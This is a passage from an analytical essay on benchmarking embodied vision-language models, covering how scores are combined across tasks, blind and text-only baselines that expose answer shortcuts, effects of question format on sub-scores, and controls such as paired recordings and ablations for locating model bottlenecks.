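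Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one also has problems. The product of GPT-4V's eight MFE-ETP scores is 0.4 per cent, yet the model wrote acceptable plans for 19 per cent of the general tasks. A product can understate performance because the aspects overlap, a plan doesn't require all of them, and a test question can be harder than the corresponding part of a task. Taking the minimum ignores every score but the lowest. For both GPT-4V and MiniCPM, the lowest score is in temporal perception, where guessing might explain the results.

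A geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, which penalises a very low score without letting it decide everything. In the freezer example, the uneven model gets 62 and the even one gets 70. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) also suggests using a geometric mean because an ordinary mean gives extra influence to tasks on which models still have a lot of room to improve.

### Averages and win counts in model reports

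Developers of robot models combine results again at a higher level, across whole benchmarks. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) introduces a model that came first on 16 of 24 embodied benchmarks, in a comparison with up to 13 others. The wins are unevenly spread:

| Group of benchmarks | Number | First places |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at objects and places | 9 | 9 |
| Drawing paths of movement | 3 | 2 |
| Planning and correction | 4 | 3 |
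| Cognition and spatial reasoning | 8 | 2 |

Half of the benchmarks test pointing or drawing paths, and they supply 11 of the model's 16 first places. If 12 benchmarks had tested cognition and 8 had tested pointing and paths, the same success rate in each group would have given the model about 13 first places. The result is good evidence that the model is excellent at pointing, but much weaker evidence of its ability to answer questions. GPT-5.4 beat it on OpenEQA by 69.3 to 62.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on ERQA by 55.7 to 46.0.

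A single benchmark can decide which model has the highest average. Embodied-R1.5 has the highest average on the eight cognition benchmarks, 70.2 compared with 68.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It leads on only two of them but has fewer weak results. Its lead over Gemini depends on VSI-Bench, where it scores almost 13 points higher. Without that benchmark, Gemini would be ahead by 72.4 to 72.2.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Capek 0.5*, retested Embodied-R1.5 against newer models on a different selection of benchmarks. This time it came first on 2 of 26 embodied benchmarks, while their own model, Capek 0.5, came first on 17. Each model thus came first on about two-thirds of the benchmarks that its own developers selected. A team naturally trains and tests a model for the abilities it considers important, so this doesn't mean that either team chose its benchmarks unfairly. But the number of first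 places is a poor guide to how a model would do on somebody else's selection.

Six of the pointing benchmarks appear in both reports. Embodied-R1.5 ranked first on all six in its own report but on only one in the other, mainly because the competing models were stronger. Different test conditions also affected the rankings. On RoboRefIt, which tests finding an object from a description, Embodied-R1.5 scored 88.4 in its own report and 83.5 in the rerun. The higher score would have beaten Capek's 86.0. But its VSI-Bench score rose from 56.1 to 64.8, so the rerun did not lower every score.

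A developer's own benchmarks can also affect the total. Six of the 20 embodied benchmarks in the original RynnBrain report come from Dang and colleagues. On those six, their 8-billion-parameter model improved on its starting model by an average of 18 points. On the 13 outside benchmarks scored out of 100, the average gain was 8 points. The outside gain is still substantial, but averaging it with the results from the developers' own benchmarks would make it look larger.

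Counting wins also ignores how large they are. Capek 0.5 improved on its starting model on 28 of 34 benchmarks, including some general ones. A gain of 0.05 points on MMBench-EN counts as one improvement, and so does a gain of 11 points on MindCube, which tests reasoning across several views. Its drop on ERQA from 60.00 to 58.25 counts as a loss, although it amounts to seven questions. With averages, however, one large change can dominate the result. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) reports an improvement on eight of ten shared benchmarks over the earlier 8-billion-parameter model. The increase on MindCube, from 56.6 to 86.9, would alone add three points to a ten-benchmark average.

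Some reports give both the number of benchmarks a model leads and its average score. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), Molmo2-ER leads on 9 of 13 benchmarks and has the highest average, 63.8, which is 2.5 points above the runner-up. It is reassuring that the two summaries agree, but a 2.5-point lead in the average is only 32.5 points in total across 13 benchmarks, and large leads on a couple of them could account for that.

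### Scores in different units

Averaging scores across tasks also assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) identifies this hidden assumption. The assumption is doubtful even within MFE-ETP, because its formats have different chance levels, and it is harder to defend when the tests use different measures.

*Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) reports an overall score that is the plain mean of three benchmark scores. EgoPlan-Bench2 measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions, OpenEQA uses a language model's marks, and RoboVQA uses BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a reply shares with the reference answer. The RoboVQA score is itself an average of four versions of BLEU, which match phrases of up to one, two, three or four words. InternVL3-8B scores 42.3 overall and NVILA-8B scores 42.2, but their order depends on which versions of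 BLEU are included. NVILA would lead by 41.3 to 40.2 with only the four-word version, while InternVL3 would lead by 45.3 to 43.5 with only the one-word version.

Chen and colleagues choose not to average unlike measures across Capek's results. Their averages for each area of ability also leave out three trajectory benchmarks because the measures are incompatible. One of these measures is an error in pixels, which gets smaller as a model improves.

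Averaging ranks avoids the problem of combining scores in different units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of general visual tasks, ranks the models on each measure, averages the ranks within each task, and then averages across tasks. Each dataset counts equally within its task, whatever its size. However, ranks don't show how large each lead is, and the comparison between two models can depend on a third.

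MFE-ETP contains an example of a third model breaking a tie between two others. GPT-4V and MiniCPM each beat the other on four of the eight aspects, so they tie when only those two are ranked. When all six models are ranked, MiniCPM has the better average rank, 1.50 to GPT-4V's 1.56. This is because InstructBLIP, one of the weakest models overall, has the same operation-knowledge score as GPT-4V, so those two share second and third place on that aspect.

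Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that this kind of problem is general. With three or more candidates, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and also prevent a single voter from deciding everything. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the theorem to benchmarks, treating measures as voters and models as candidates. It also explores an exception long known to voting theorists, that a satisfactory rule can exist if the rankings follow certain restricted patterns. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary average, because an average uses the sizes of the scores, but those sizes then have to be comparable.

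### The case for a single number

Still, a team that needs a planner for its robot has to pick one model, and eight separate scores don't determine which one. Without a total, the team will weigh the scores informally, perhaps focusing on the most striking difference. A published formula at least lets other people check the weights and disagree with them.

A total also has a smaller standard error than the scores it combines. GPT-4V's standard error is 6.3 points on operation knowledge but 1.7 on its total. A developer checking whether a new version of a model is better overall may therefore be able to detect small gains across many aspects in the total, even when no single aspect has changed by more than chance could explain.

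A fixed total also makes selective reporting harder. GPT-4V and MiniCPM each lead on half of MFE-ETP's aspects, so either developer could have advertised only the aspects on which its model led. The same applies to whole benchmarks. *Embodied-R1.5* criticises the field for testing on different subsets with improvised scripts, and its release includes EmbodiedEvalKit, shared software that supports more than 25 embodied benchmarks. If all developers had to report the same suite, none could improve a total by choosing which tests to include.

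One total doesn't have to serve every user, though. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark as producing a profile of scores for each model, which users can weight to get their own rankings. Someone building glasses that find lost badges could put most of the weight on spatial questions, while someone building a household planner could put more on operation knowledge and step sequence. The protection against selective reporting remains only if users choose their weights before they see which model ranks first.

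## How answers can be right without the visual evidence

Soon after Das and colleagues introduced embodied question answering, *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) described a program that never saw the simulated houses but outscored nearly every agent that explored them. The program turned each word of a question into a list of numbers, averaged the lists, and picked an answer from the average, based on which answers tended to go with which words in the training questions.

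Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, list its score as 50.3 per cent. The best earlier agent scored 53.6 per cent when it started ten actions (about a metre) from the object, but 46.2 per cent from 30 actions away and 44.3 per cent from 50.

Repetition explains most of this. All but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, and although the houses were different, the answers tended to be the same. A program that gave each question's most frequent answer in the training data scored about 48 per cent. Brown, grey or black was the right answer to 59 per cent of questions in the whole dataset, even though Das and colleagues had removed the questions with the most predictable answers.

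Anand and colleagues concluded that the agents weren't using their surroundings effectively. They also gave a question-answering model the last five frames of the shortest path to the object. It scored about 56 per cent, only six points more than the program that received no images. Some of those frames probably showed the object poorly, so better views might have helped more.

To address this, Wu, Jiang and Yang scored navigation alongside the answers. The blind program makes no progress towards the object, while their own agent, starting 11 metres away, got 2.4 metres closer on average. They argued that such progress makes an agent's answers more credible. The progress is weak support, because their agent still stopped more than eight metres from the object on average, and its answer score of 47.3 per cent was below the blind program's.

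Nobody had trained the models on OpenEQA's questions, so their blind scores came from general knowledge of homes and offices instead. Without frames, GPT-4 scored 33.5 and LLaMA-2 scored 28.3. GPT-4V scored 49.6 with frames, only 30 per cent of the way from GPT-4's blind score to the human score of 86.8. On spatial questions, Majumdar and colleagues found that the models of that time performed little better with visual input than blind models did without it. In the active setting, GPT-4 scored 34.4 with a text description of the building an agent had explored, and 35.5 without it.

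Models' scores without images vary widely across newer tests. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 22 to 26 per cent without images on four-choice questions about robot plans, where guessing would give 25. *Lost on Campus* (2026) reports similar results for outdoor questions. Other tests are easier to answer without images. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points on some of the 13 tasks but by almost nothing on three. Gemma 4 31B scored 100 per cent without images on an extra multiple-choice task about volume, whose options had a fixed layout.

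### One model with different amounts of evidence

A blind score doesn't show whether an exploring agent gathers the evidence it needs. Garg, Pandey and colleagues test this in *Answering Without Arriving* by keeping the questions and the model the same and changing only what the model receives.

Each of the 200 episodes takes place in a simulated house, where a robot has to find an object it can't see from its starting point. The researchers' software worked out a reference route to each object. Fifty routes stay in one room, 50 cover two rooms, 50 cover three, and 50 cover four or more. The researchers used templates to turn the simulator's logs of these routes into 800 questions about things the robot passed, such as whether it saw a sink before or after a houseplant. The model was Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

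| What the model received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance level) | 33.0 |
| Answer options only | 39.0 |
| Question, options and the name of the target's room | 45.4 |
| Question, options and frames from its own search | 45.5 |
| Question, options and selected frames from the reference route | 57.4 |

The last row is an **oracle condition**, in which the researchers give the model the observations they selected as relevant to the question. Here the simulator replays the reference route, and the model receives the frames stored for each question.

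When the model steered the robot itself, it reached no target in 200 attempts. It travelled about a metre on average, and half of its attempts lasted nine actions or fewer. Nobody could have told from the 45.5 per cent figure that the robot had hardly moved. The experimental setup was partly responsible for the poor navigation. The model chose each action from the current image alone, with no memory of earlier ones, and the software ended 172 attempts because the robot had taken eight actions in a row without changing position. Turning and looking up counted towards those eight, so a robot that stood still to look around was soon cut off.

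Garg and colleagues take the 12-point difference between the last two rows as a sign that the evidence was available along the route but the agent didn't gather it. That seems right, but the 12 points don't measure navigation alone, because the oracle condition supplies the right route and also selects the right moments.

The results for each family of questions show that the agent's own pictures did make a difference, even though the overall scores of 45.4 and 45.5 are nearly identical.

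| Question family | Questions | Options only | No images | Own search | Reference route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence across rooms | 131 | 51.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 69.5 |
| Count over the whole route | 120 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rooms visited | 116 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 68.1 |
| Existence | 113 | 31.0 | 57.5 | 40.7 | 71.4 |
| Presence-change | 102 | 49.0 | 36.3 | 61.8 | 39.6 |
| Room identification | 80 | 28.7 | 65.0 | 46.3 | 65.4 |
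| Order | 73 | 60.3 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 73.2 |
| Counting | 65 | 24.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

Compared with the run without images, the agent gained about 42 correct answers in four families and lost about 41 in three others, so its total barely changed even though many of its answers did. Part of the loss may come from the prompts, because the blind prompt names the room that contains the target and the agent's answering prompt doesn't.

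### Three defects in the questions

Garg and colleagues also audited their questions and found three defects. One was that the model could answer many of the questions from text. They put four families of questions in this group (persistence, existence, room identification and order), which make up 397 of the 800 questions.

The evidence is strongest for room identification, where the model scored 65.0 without images and 65.4 with frames from the reference route. A model can often guess the room from common knowledge, such as that kettles are usually in kitchens. The room name in the blind prompt may also have helped, but the researchers didn't test the model without it.

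The evidence is weaker for the order family. The model scored 60.3 per cent from the options alone, but the printed example has only two options, "before" and "after". If all 73 questions have two options, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model's lead of seven or eight questions could be luck. Adding the question's text lowered the score to 43.8 per cent, which is odd if the text gives the answer away.

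For presence-change questions, the selected frames can instead omit the observation that decides the answer. One example from the training data is "Was a bed visible at some point but then gone from view later?" The bed appears in the robot's first two frames, then the robot turns away, so the correct answer is "yes". But the file lists only those two frames as evidence. A model that correctly identifies the bed in both frames could therefore reasonably answer "no". This would explain why the model scored only 39.6 on this family of questions with frames from the reference route, compared with 61.8 after its own search.

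The third defect affects questions about the number of rooms visited. In 69 of the 116 questions, the correct answer equalled the number of images supplied. Answering with the number of images therefore scores 59.5 per cent without looking at any of them, while always giving the most common answer scores 39.7. The model scored 68.1, and Garg and colleagues warn against attributing its lead of roughly nine points over the image count to vision.

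In the published counts, the number of images is never higher than the number of rooms, so it also rules out some answers. Someone who always answered "two" when given one or two images, and "four" when given three or four, would get 81 of the 116 questions right, or 69.8 per cent, which is more than the model's 68.1 per cent. This rule relies on knowing how the test's answers are distributed, so its success doesn't show that the model counted images, but the model's score is no evidence that it looked at them.

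The last two defects push the oracle score in opposite directions. Without the presence-change questions, the reference route would score about 60 per cent and the agent's own search about 43, a gap of 17 points. Without the room-count questions as well, the scores would be about 58 and 45. This gap of 13 points is close to the original 12, so the main finding still holds. The blind run scores about 50 on the same six families, so the agent did worse with its own pictures than the model did with none.

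### Training on the test's own text

Running a model blind measures what it can already guess. It doesn't measure what a model could learn to guess from regularities in the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers check for this before they release a test. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
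2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, which it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat until it has answered all five parts this way.

Each question's bias score is the probability the model gave to the correct option or, for numerical questions, the mean relative accuracy of the model's estimate. Comparing the model's average score before and after training separates what it already knew from what it learned from the test.

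| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial, templates) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (spatial, templates) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to need images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind test may not show how much a model can learn from a benchmark's text. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5, about the same as on MMStar, but after training it gained 13.6 points on those questions and only 5.4 on MMStar. Conversely, there was almost nothing to learn from MMMU's text, yet GPT-4o scored 52.3 per cent on its multiple-choice questions without images, presumably because it already knew the facts.

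More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Object sizes are also predictable. The longest side of a dishwasher in VSI-Bench averages 90 centimetres and rarely differs from that by more than a few centimetres. A simple statistical model that mostly answered with the usual size for each kind of object scored 61.4 per cent on the size questions.

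Brown and colleagues then removed the most guessable questions from VSI-Bench, using a hand-written filter for each question type. They dropped 2,768 of the 5,130 questions and released the other 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on similar questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
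| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 28.2 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 |

Blind scores were bound to fall because the filters targeted guessable questions, so the gap between scores with and without visual input is better evidence of the filters' effect. For the trained LLaVA model, this gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4, so the smaller test doesn't explain the increase. However, the gap hardly changed for the models with the lowest blind scores.

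The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2 per cent of the easy ones. The drop from 57.1 to 48.7 on the new version therefore doesn't show that 8.4 points of the old score came from guessing. Some shortcuts also remain, since the trained model still scored 12 points more than the untrained one when both were tested without video.

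### Training data that resembles the test

When a developer's training questions come from the same templates as the test, training can raise a model's score almost as much without video as with it. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 training questions about different rooms from the same three collections of room scans. Training on these questions raised the LLaVA model's score by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it.

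Training improved the model's score almost as much without video (18.8 points) as with it, so most of the improvement doesn't require better perception. A developer who reported only the gain with video would seem to have taught the model a lot about space. On the debiased version, training added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, so more of the gain depended on seeing. The 18.8 points don't measure how much of the improvement came from guessing, because the model could still have learned to judge distances by eye in cases where a good guess would also have worked.

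These results make it harder to interpret other gains from training on data that matches the benchmark, such as RynnBrain's 25-point improvement on its own spatial questions. Scores obtained with images don't show how much of that gain came from learning about rooms and how much from learning which answers are common. Testing the model without images before and after training would help separate the two.

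Training and test questions can also overlap by covering the same rooms, and Brown and colleagues measured one form of this overlap. Their random split of the test could put questions about one room in both the training and held-out parts. When they kept each room's questions together, the text-only model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The simpler statistical model's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of questions about the order in which objects appear. Shared templates therefore matter much more than shared rooms for a model that reads only text. A model trained on video of a test room could also memorize the room itself, which this experiment can't measure.

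The same problem affects models that take 3D scans of a room as input. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied SQA3D, a benchmark in which each question comes with a description of where the asker is standing. The best scores on it had risen from 30 to over 50 per cent in a few years. Ma and colleagues trained a language model only on the text of the questions and answers, and it matched or beat recent models that had the scans.

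To build a stricter test, Real-3DQA, researchers took three models that use scans and trained a "blind" copy of each without them. They dropped any question that at least one of the models and its blind copy both answered correctly, then dropped those that GPT-4o mini could answer from text. Scores fell by more than 60 per cent. Some of that fall comes from the filter itself, because its first step removes only questions that a model with scans got right. Even a model that used the scan for every question could therefore lose many points.

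### What a blind score leaves open

One objection is that guessing well is part of a robot's job. A robot sent for milk should try the fridge first. Majumdar and colleagues interpreted OpenEQA's high blind scores as a sign that the world is regular, and a robot that ignored those regularities would waste a lot of time. Removing typical answers can also make a test less realistic. If a team drops questions about normal-sized dishwashers, a model with sensible expectations will do worse on the test than it would in most kitchens.

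This is a good argument for wanting models to know about homes, but a weaker one for counting a guess as an observation. Such knowledge is most useful for deciding where to look. People usually ask about a particular home, such as whether someone left the microwave open, because they don't know whether it follows the pattern. The robot then needs to notice when the usual answer is wrong, which an average score over mostly typical cases doesn't measure well.

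A second objection is that a blind score doesn't show how much a model with images relied on guessing. A model that sees a kettle in the kitchen and one that assumes it's there give the same answer. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the model scored 45.4 per cent blind and 57.4 per cent with the reference route. If *s* and *b* are the two scores as shares of all questions, the share that the model got right both times is

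at least *s* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *s* and *b*.

The figure here could be anywhere from 2.8 to 45.4 per cent. Question-by-question results would determine it, but they wouldn't rule out the possibility that the model used the images in every one of those cases.

Research on text-only tests supports this objection. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers picked examples that a model could solve from part of the text, then edited the rest so that the correct answer changed. Models that saw the whole text used the new information, even though they had been trained on data full of shortcuts. These were language models, so the finding may not carry over to images, but it shows that a model can use the evidence even when a blind model scores high without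 it.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains why the usual blind tests can't establish whether a model relies on the images. If researchers train a separate model without images, they learn about the dataset rather than the model they want to evaluate. If they remove the images from the original model's input, it may behave strangely because it wasn't trained for that situation. In the study by Garg and colleagues, for example, the blind model sometimes treated the room name in its prompt as the robot's location and declined to answer about other rooms.

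A low blind score doesn't prove that a test is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some simple patterns become visible only when a model has the full input. In *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025), Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues describe a shortcut in VSI-Super-Recall, a video test introduced with *Cambrian-S* (2025) that was supposed to require a lasting sense of space. An object such as a teddy bear appears in four places during a long video, and the model has to put the places in order. Udandarao and colleagues used a small program that compares pictures with words. It kept the four frames that best matched "teddy bear" and checked which place each one resembled. It scored 98.3 per cent on ten-minute videos, while the Cambrian-S model scored 45.0. The program uses the images, so a blind test wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

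Other objections apply only to the study by Garg and colleagues. It used one small model for the main comparison, ran each condition once, and showed the model simple computer graphics at 256 by 256 pixels, in which a logged object could be as small as 33 pixels. A better model would probably navigate more successfully. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 83 per cent of the interactive tasks and answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly. However, several smaller models there also answered a moderate share of questions correctly while completing almost no tasks, so the result Garg and colleagues found is not unique to their agent.

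The simple graphics could explain why the score was only 57.4 per cent with the right frames, but not why the agent did 12 points worse with its own frames, since both sets come from the same simulator. A larger model wouldn't fix the missing frames or the room counts, which are problems with the test. It's less clear whether a larger model would guess better from text. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one model and found that blind scores rose with size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

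### Controls that would settle a case

The most direct control is to ask the same question about two recordings that differ only in the fact that determines the answer. A team with a simulator could record a walk through a kitchen twice, once with the microwave open and once with it closed, ask whether the microwave is open, and give credit only if the model is right both times. A model that always answers "no" scores zero, and one that guesses at random averages 25 per cent. VQA v2, an earlier dataset of questions about photographs, used pairs of images in a similar way.

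Ma and colleagues use a version of this for spatial questions. They leave the room as it is and turn the imaginary observer by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so that the correct answer to "What is on my right?" changes. They calculate the percentages of four-question sets in which the model got at least one, two, three and four answers right, then average these four percentages. This average equals ordinary accuracy over all the questions, because a set with three right answers, for example, counts towards three of the four percentages. It therefore gives no extra credit for consistency, and the share of sets with all four answers right is the better figure to report.

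Repeating a video should not change the count of distinct objects in it. But when Udandarao and colleagues played the same video up to five times in a row and had Cambrian-S count the objects, the model's mean relative accuracy fell from 42 per cent to zero. The model divides the video into segments and adds up the counts. This method assumes that the camera never returns to a room, but a household robot returns to the same rooms all day.

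To test whether a model uses its images, a team can replace them with the same number of blank ones, or with images from another house. Unlike a blind run, this keeps the prompt's format the same. Garg and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, with a fixed number of images for every question, so that the number can't reveal how many rooms the robot visited. They also recommend including the later frame that shows an object is gone, and repeating the blind run without the room name. A team can also remove only the frame that decides the answer. If the model is just as accurate without that frame, the model was probably relying on something else.

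A team can also learn more from an ordinary blind run by separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The model's accuracy with images on the questions it got wrong shows how often the images correct a wrong answer. Its error rate with images on the other questions shows how often they mislead it. Because a model choosing among answer options can correct some answers by luck, the team should compare its accuracy on the first group with its accuracy on the same questions in a second blind run that uses a different random seed or option order.

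Measuring the effect of overlap with the training data needs a separate experiment. A team could train four copies of one model, each on a different combination of question templates (the test's or new ones) and rooms (the test's or new ones). The training sets must leave out the test questions themselves. Each copy would then take the same test with and without images. Differences between the copies would show how many points come from familiar wording and how many from familiar rooms, and the runs without images would show how much of each gain remains when the model has no visual input.

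## What a sub-score can diagnose

A benchmark's sub-scores are supposed to show a team what to improve in a model. From MFE-ETP's sub-scores, Zhang and colleagues concluded that models are generally worse at perceiving objects, space and time than at understanding tasks, so they recommended adding object detectors and 3D information. The raw scores seem to support this conclusion, since task understanding is the highest of the three capabilities for four of the six models, including the two strongest.

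MFE-ETP tests different abilities in different formats, and guessing earns far higher scores in some formats than in others. A gap between two sub-scores could therefore come from the abilities, the formats or both.

### How much survives a correction for guessing

The table shows how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the two strongest models covered. Only the 50 per cent chance level for goals follows from the format. The other chance levels are assumptions based on the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, where the number of options varies.

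| Aspect | Format | Assumed chance (%) | GPT-4V, corrected | MiniCPM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | own words | 0 | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| Property | any of three options | 14 | 51.1 | 45.9 |
| Spatial | one of four options | 25 | 36.4 | 54.0 |
| Temporal | sorting and yes/no | 27 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Relevant object | own words | 0 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| Operation knowledge | one of four options | 25 | 61.6 | 76.9 |
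| Step sequence | one of four options | 25 | 16.0 | 26.1 |
| Goal | yes/no | 50 | 66.0 | 26.0 |

GPT-4V now averages 49 on task understanding and 43 on object understanding, a gap of 6 points, down from 14.5 in the raw scores. MiniCPM's raw score was almost 8 points higher on task understanding, but it now averages 41 there and 45 on object understanding. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Some step-sequence questions ask for an ordering of four steps, and if they all did, task understanding would average 54 for GPT-4V and 45 for MiniCPM.

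Spatio-temporal perception is still the lowest-scoring capability for both models, at 20 and 27, but largely because of the temporal questions. On spatial questions alone, MiniCPM does better than on task understanding, so the general claim about perception mostly fails. Neither model did clearly better than chance on the temporal questions, though, and GPT-4V may be somewhat weaker at perception.

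The correction can't help with the weaker models, because some of their scores are below chance and may partly reflect formatting errors. BLIP-2 scored 67.3 per cent on operation knowledge but 2.3 per cent on object properties, where a question could require several answers at once. A team that attributed the second score to a lack of object knowledge might fix the wrong problem.

The correction also doesn't remove every effect of format, because answer options provide hints as well as chances to guess. In one of the printed failures, GPT-4V called a radish a stapler. It might well have chosen "radish" from a list of four vegetables, or even from a list of four unrelated things.

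### The same subject in different formats

*OST-Bench* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same spatial relations with several kinds of question. In each round, the model sees a batch of frames from a walk through a building and then answers a question. It may have to judge a statement, choose an answer, say in which round something was true, or give a number. For questions that ask for a number, the chance level is the score from always giving the average answer.

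| Subject | Format | Chance | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an object | judgement | 36.0 | 51.5 | 90.5 |
| Direction of an object | which round | 33.2 | 23.4 | 93.3 |
| Direction of an object | estimate | 47.6 | 28.6 | 54.3 |
| Distance to an object | judgement | 36.0 | 44.9 | 93.4 |
| Distance to an object | which round | 31.2 | 53.6 | 94.5 |
| Distance to an object | estimate | 30.3 | 23.9 | 60.1 |

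GPT-4.1 scores higher on direction than on distance in the judgement questions, but 30 points lower on direction in the questions about rounds. The estimates are hardly usable for diagnosing direction, since people beat a constant guess by only seven points. Part of the disagreement is legitimate, because questions about rounds also require memory. But a benchmark that used only one of these formats would have reported a single score for "direction" without showing that it depends on the question format.

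ERQA-Plus offers a closer comparison, because Yang and Fernando gave models the same questions with and without the answer options. For the open answers, they measured how similar the model's wording was in meaning to the reference. Qwen3-VL-32B's five categories come out in nearly the opposite order:

| Category | With options (%) | Own words (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 93.3 | 50.4 |
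| Common sense | 88.6 | 55.4 |
| Action-centric | 84.5 | 56.3 |
| Perceptual | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Navigational | 80.1 | 55.9 |

Yang and Fernando interpret such reversals as a difference between recognising an answer and producing one. The similarity measure could also explain them. Many perceptual questions have short answers such as "the cup", which a model can easily match word for word, while an answer about someone's role in a joint task can be correctly worded in many ways. Which category looks weakest therefore depends on the format. The format matters much less for ranking models, since the same model leads overall in both.

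Scores in small categories can also differ by chance. The ERQA-Plus scores for temporal reasoning are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests the category has 15 questions. Yang and Fernando call RoboBrain 2.5's performance on temporal reasoning and path planning their most significant finding, since this 8-billion-parameter model beat the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B by 73.3 to 46.7 on temporal reasoning. With 15 questions, that is 11 correct answers against 7. Even if RoboBrain got every question right that Qwen did, a four-to-nothing split in either direction on the remaining questions would happen one time in eight if the models were equally good.

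### Supplying what the model may have missed

A team can test a suspected bottleneck by removing it and seeing whether performance improves, rather than inferring it from a low score. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4V on 50 household tasks. They first had it plan from the image and a general description, then added three kinds of information to the prompt, one after another. One kind was object information, which for the food task was that the food on the table was an apple and a pie.

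| Information in the prompt | Acceptable plans (%) | Plans out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Image and general description | 22 | 11 |
| + object facts | 34 | 17 |
| + spatio-temporal facts | 72 | 36 |
| + task knowledge | 80 | 40 |

This is better evidence than a low sub-score because only the information changes, while the task, answer format, marking rule and model stay the same. If GPT-4V had already extracted the spatial facts from the image and used them properly, repeating them in words should have made little difference, but success more than doubled. The increase of 19 plans is very unlikely to be luck. Even if the added facts had also spoiled as many previously good plans as these totals allow, an imbalance this large would occur less than one time in a hundred if gains and losses were equally likely.

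The gain from task knowledge, by contrast, could be chance. It added four successful plans, and if no plan got worse, a change that consistent would occur by chance one time in eight. The paper's chart shows this rise, although its wording could suggest that the addition undid some of the earlier gain. Task knowledge may have helped so little because only 14 plans were still failing before it was added, which left less to gain. GPT-4V probably also knew much of it already, and some of the remaining failures may have had causes that no fact about the task would fix. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4V sometimes repeated actions, invented actions outside the permitted list, and could not plan accurately for tasks with too many objects.

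The order in which facts were added limits what the experiment can show. The model received the spatio-temporal facts after the object facts, and the two may be useful only together. For example, the fact that something is out of reach doesn't help a model that hasn't detected the pie. Task knowledge always came last, so it could only correct errors that remained after the other facts were added. If it had come first, its gain might have been larger and the gain from spatio-temporal facts smaller.

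A model may also fail because it lacks evidence rather than an ability. If the added text gives the location of an unseen freezer and whether its door is closed, it supplies information that even perfect perception couldn't have got from the picture. The text may also do part of the planning, since stating that something is out of reach makes a "navigate to" step almost inevitable. Even the object facts involve more than one category in the scheme, because mentioning the apple and the pie but not the plates reveals which objects are relevant, and MFE-ETP counts identifying those as task understanding.

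Still, other studies suggest the same thing. In *MuEP*, another benchmark of embodied planning, models that got a text description of their surroundings usually did better than models that got images. Zheng and colleagues describe a study, Spatial-MM, in which supplying boxes around objects or a graph of their relations greatly improved answers to questions that required several steps of spatial reasoning, but asking the model to reason step by step did not.

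Zhang and colleagues also looked for the bottleneck with a linear regression that predicts whether GPT-4V's plan for a task succeeded from its accuracy on each aspect of that task. Spatial perception had by far the largest coefficient, 0.4, followed by object type at 0.14. Temporal perception had a coefficient of −0.1, which taken literally would mean that better temporal perception makes plans worse. The paper reasonably rejects that reading, but the spatial coefficient deserves the same caution. The benchmark has about nine questions per task for eight aspects, so each predictor is often little more than one right or wrong answer, and only 19 of the 100 general plans succeeded.

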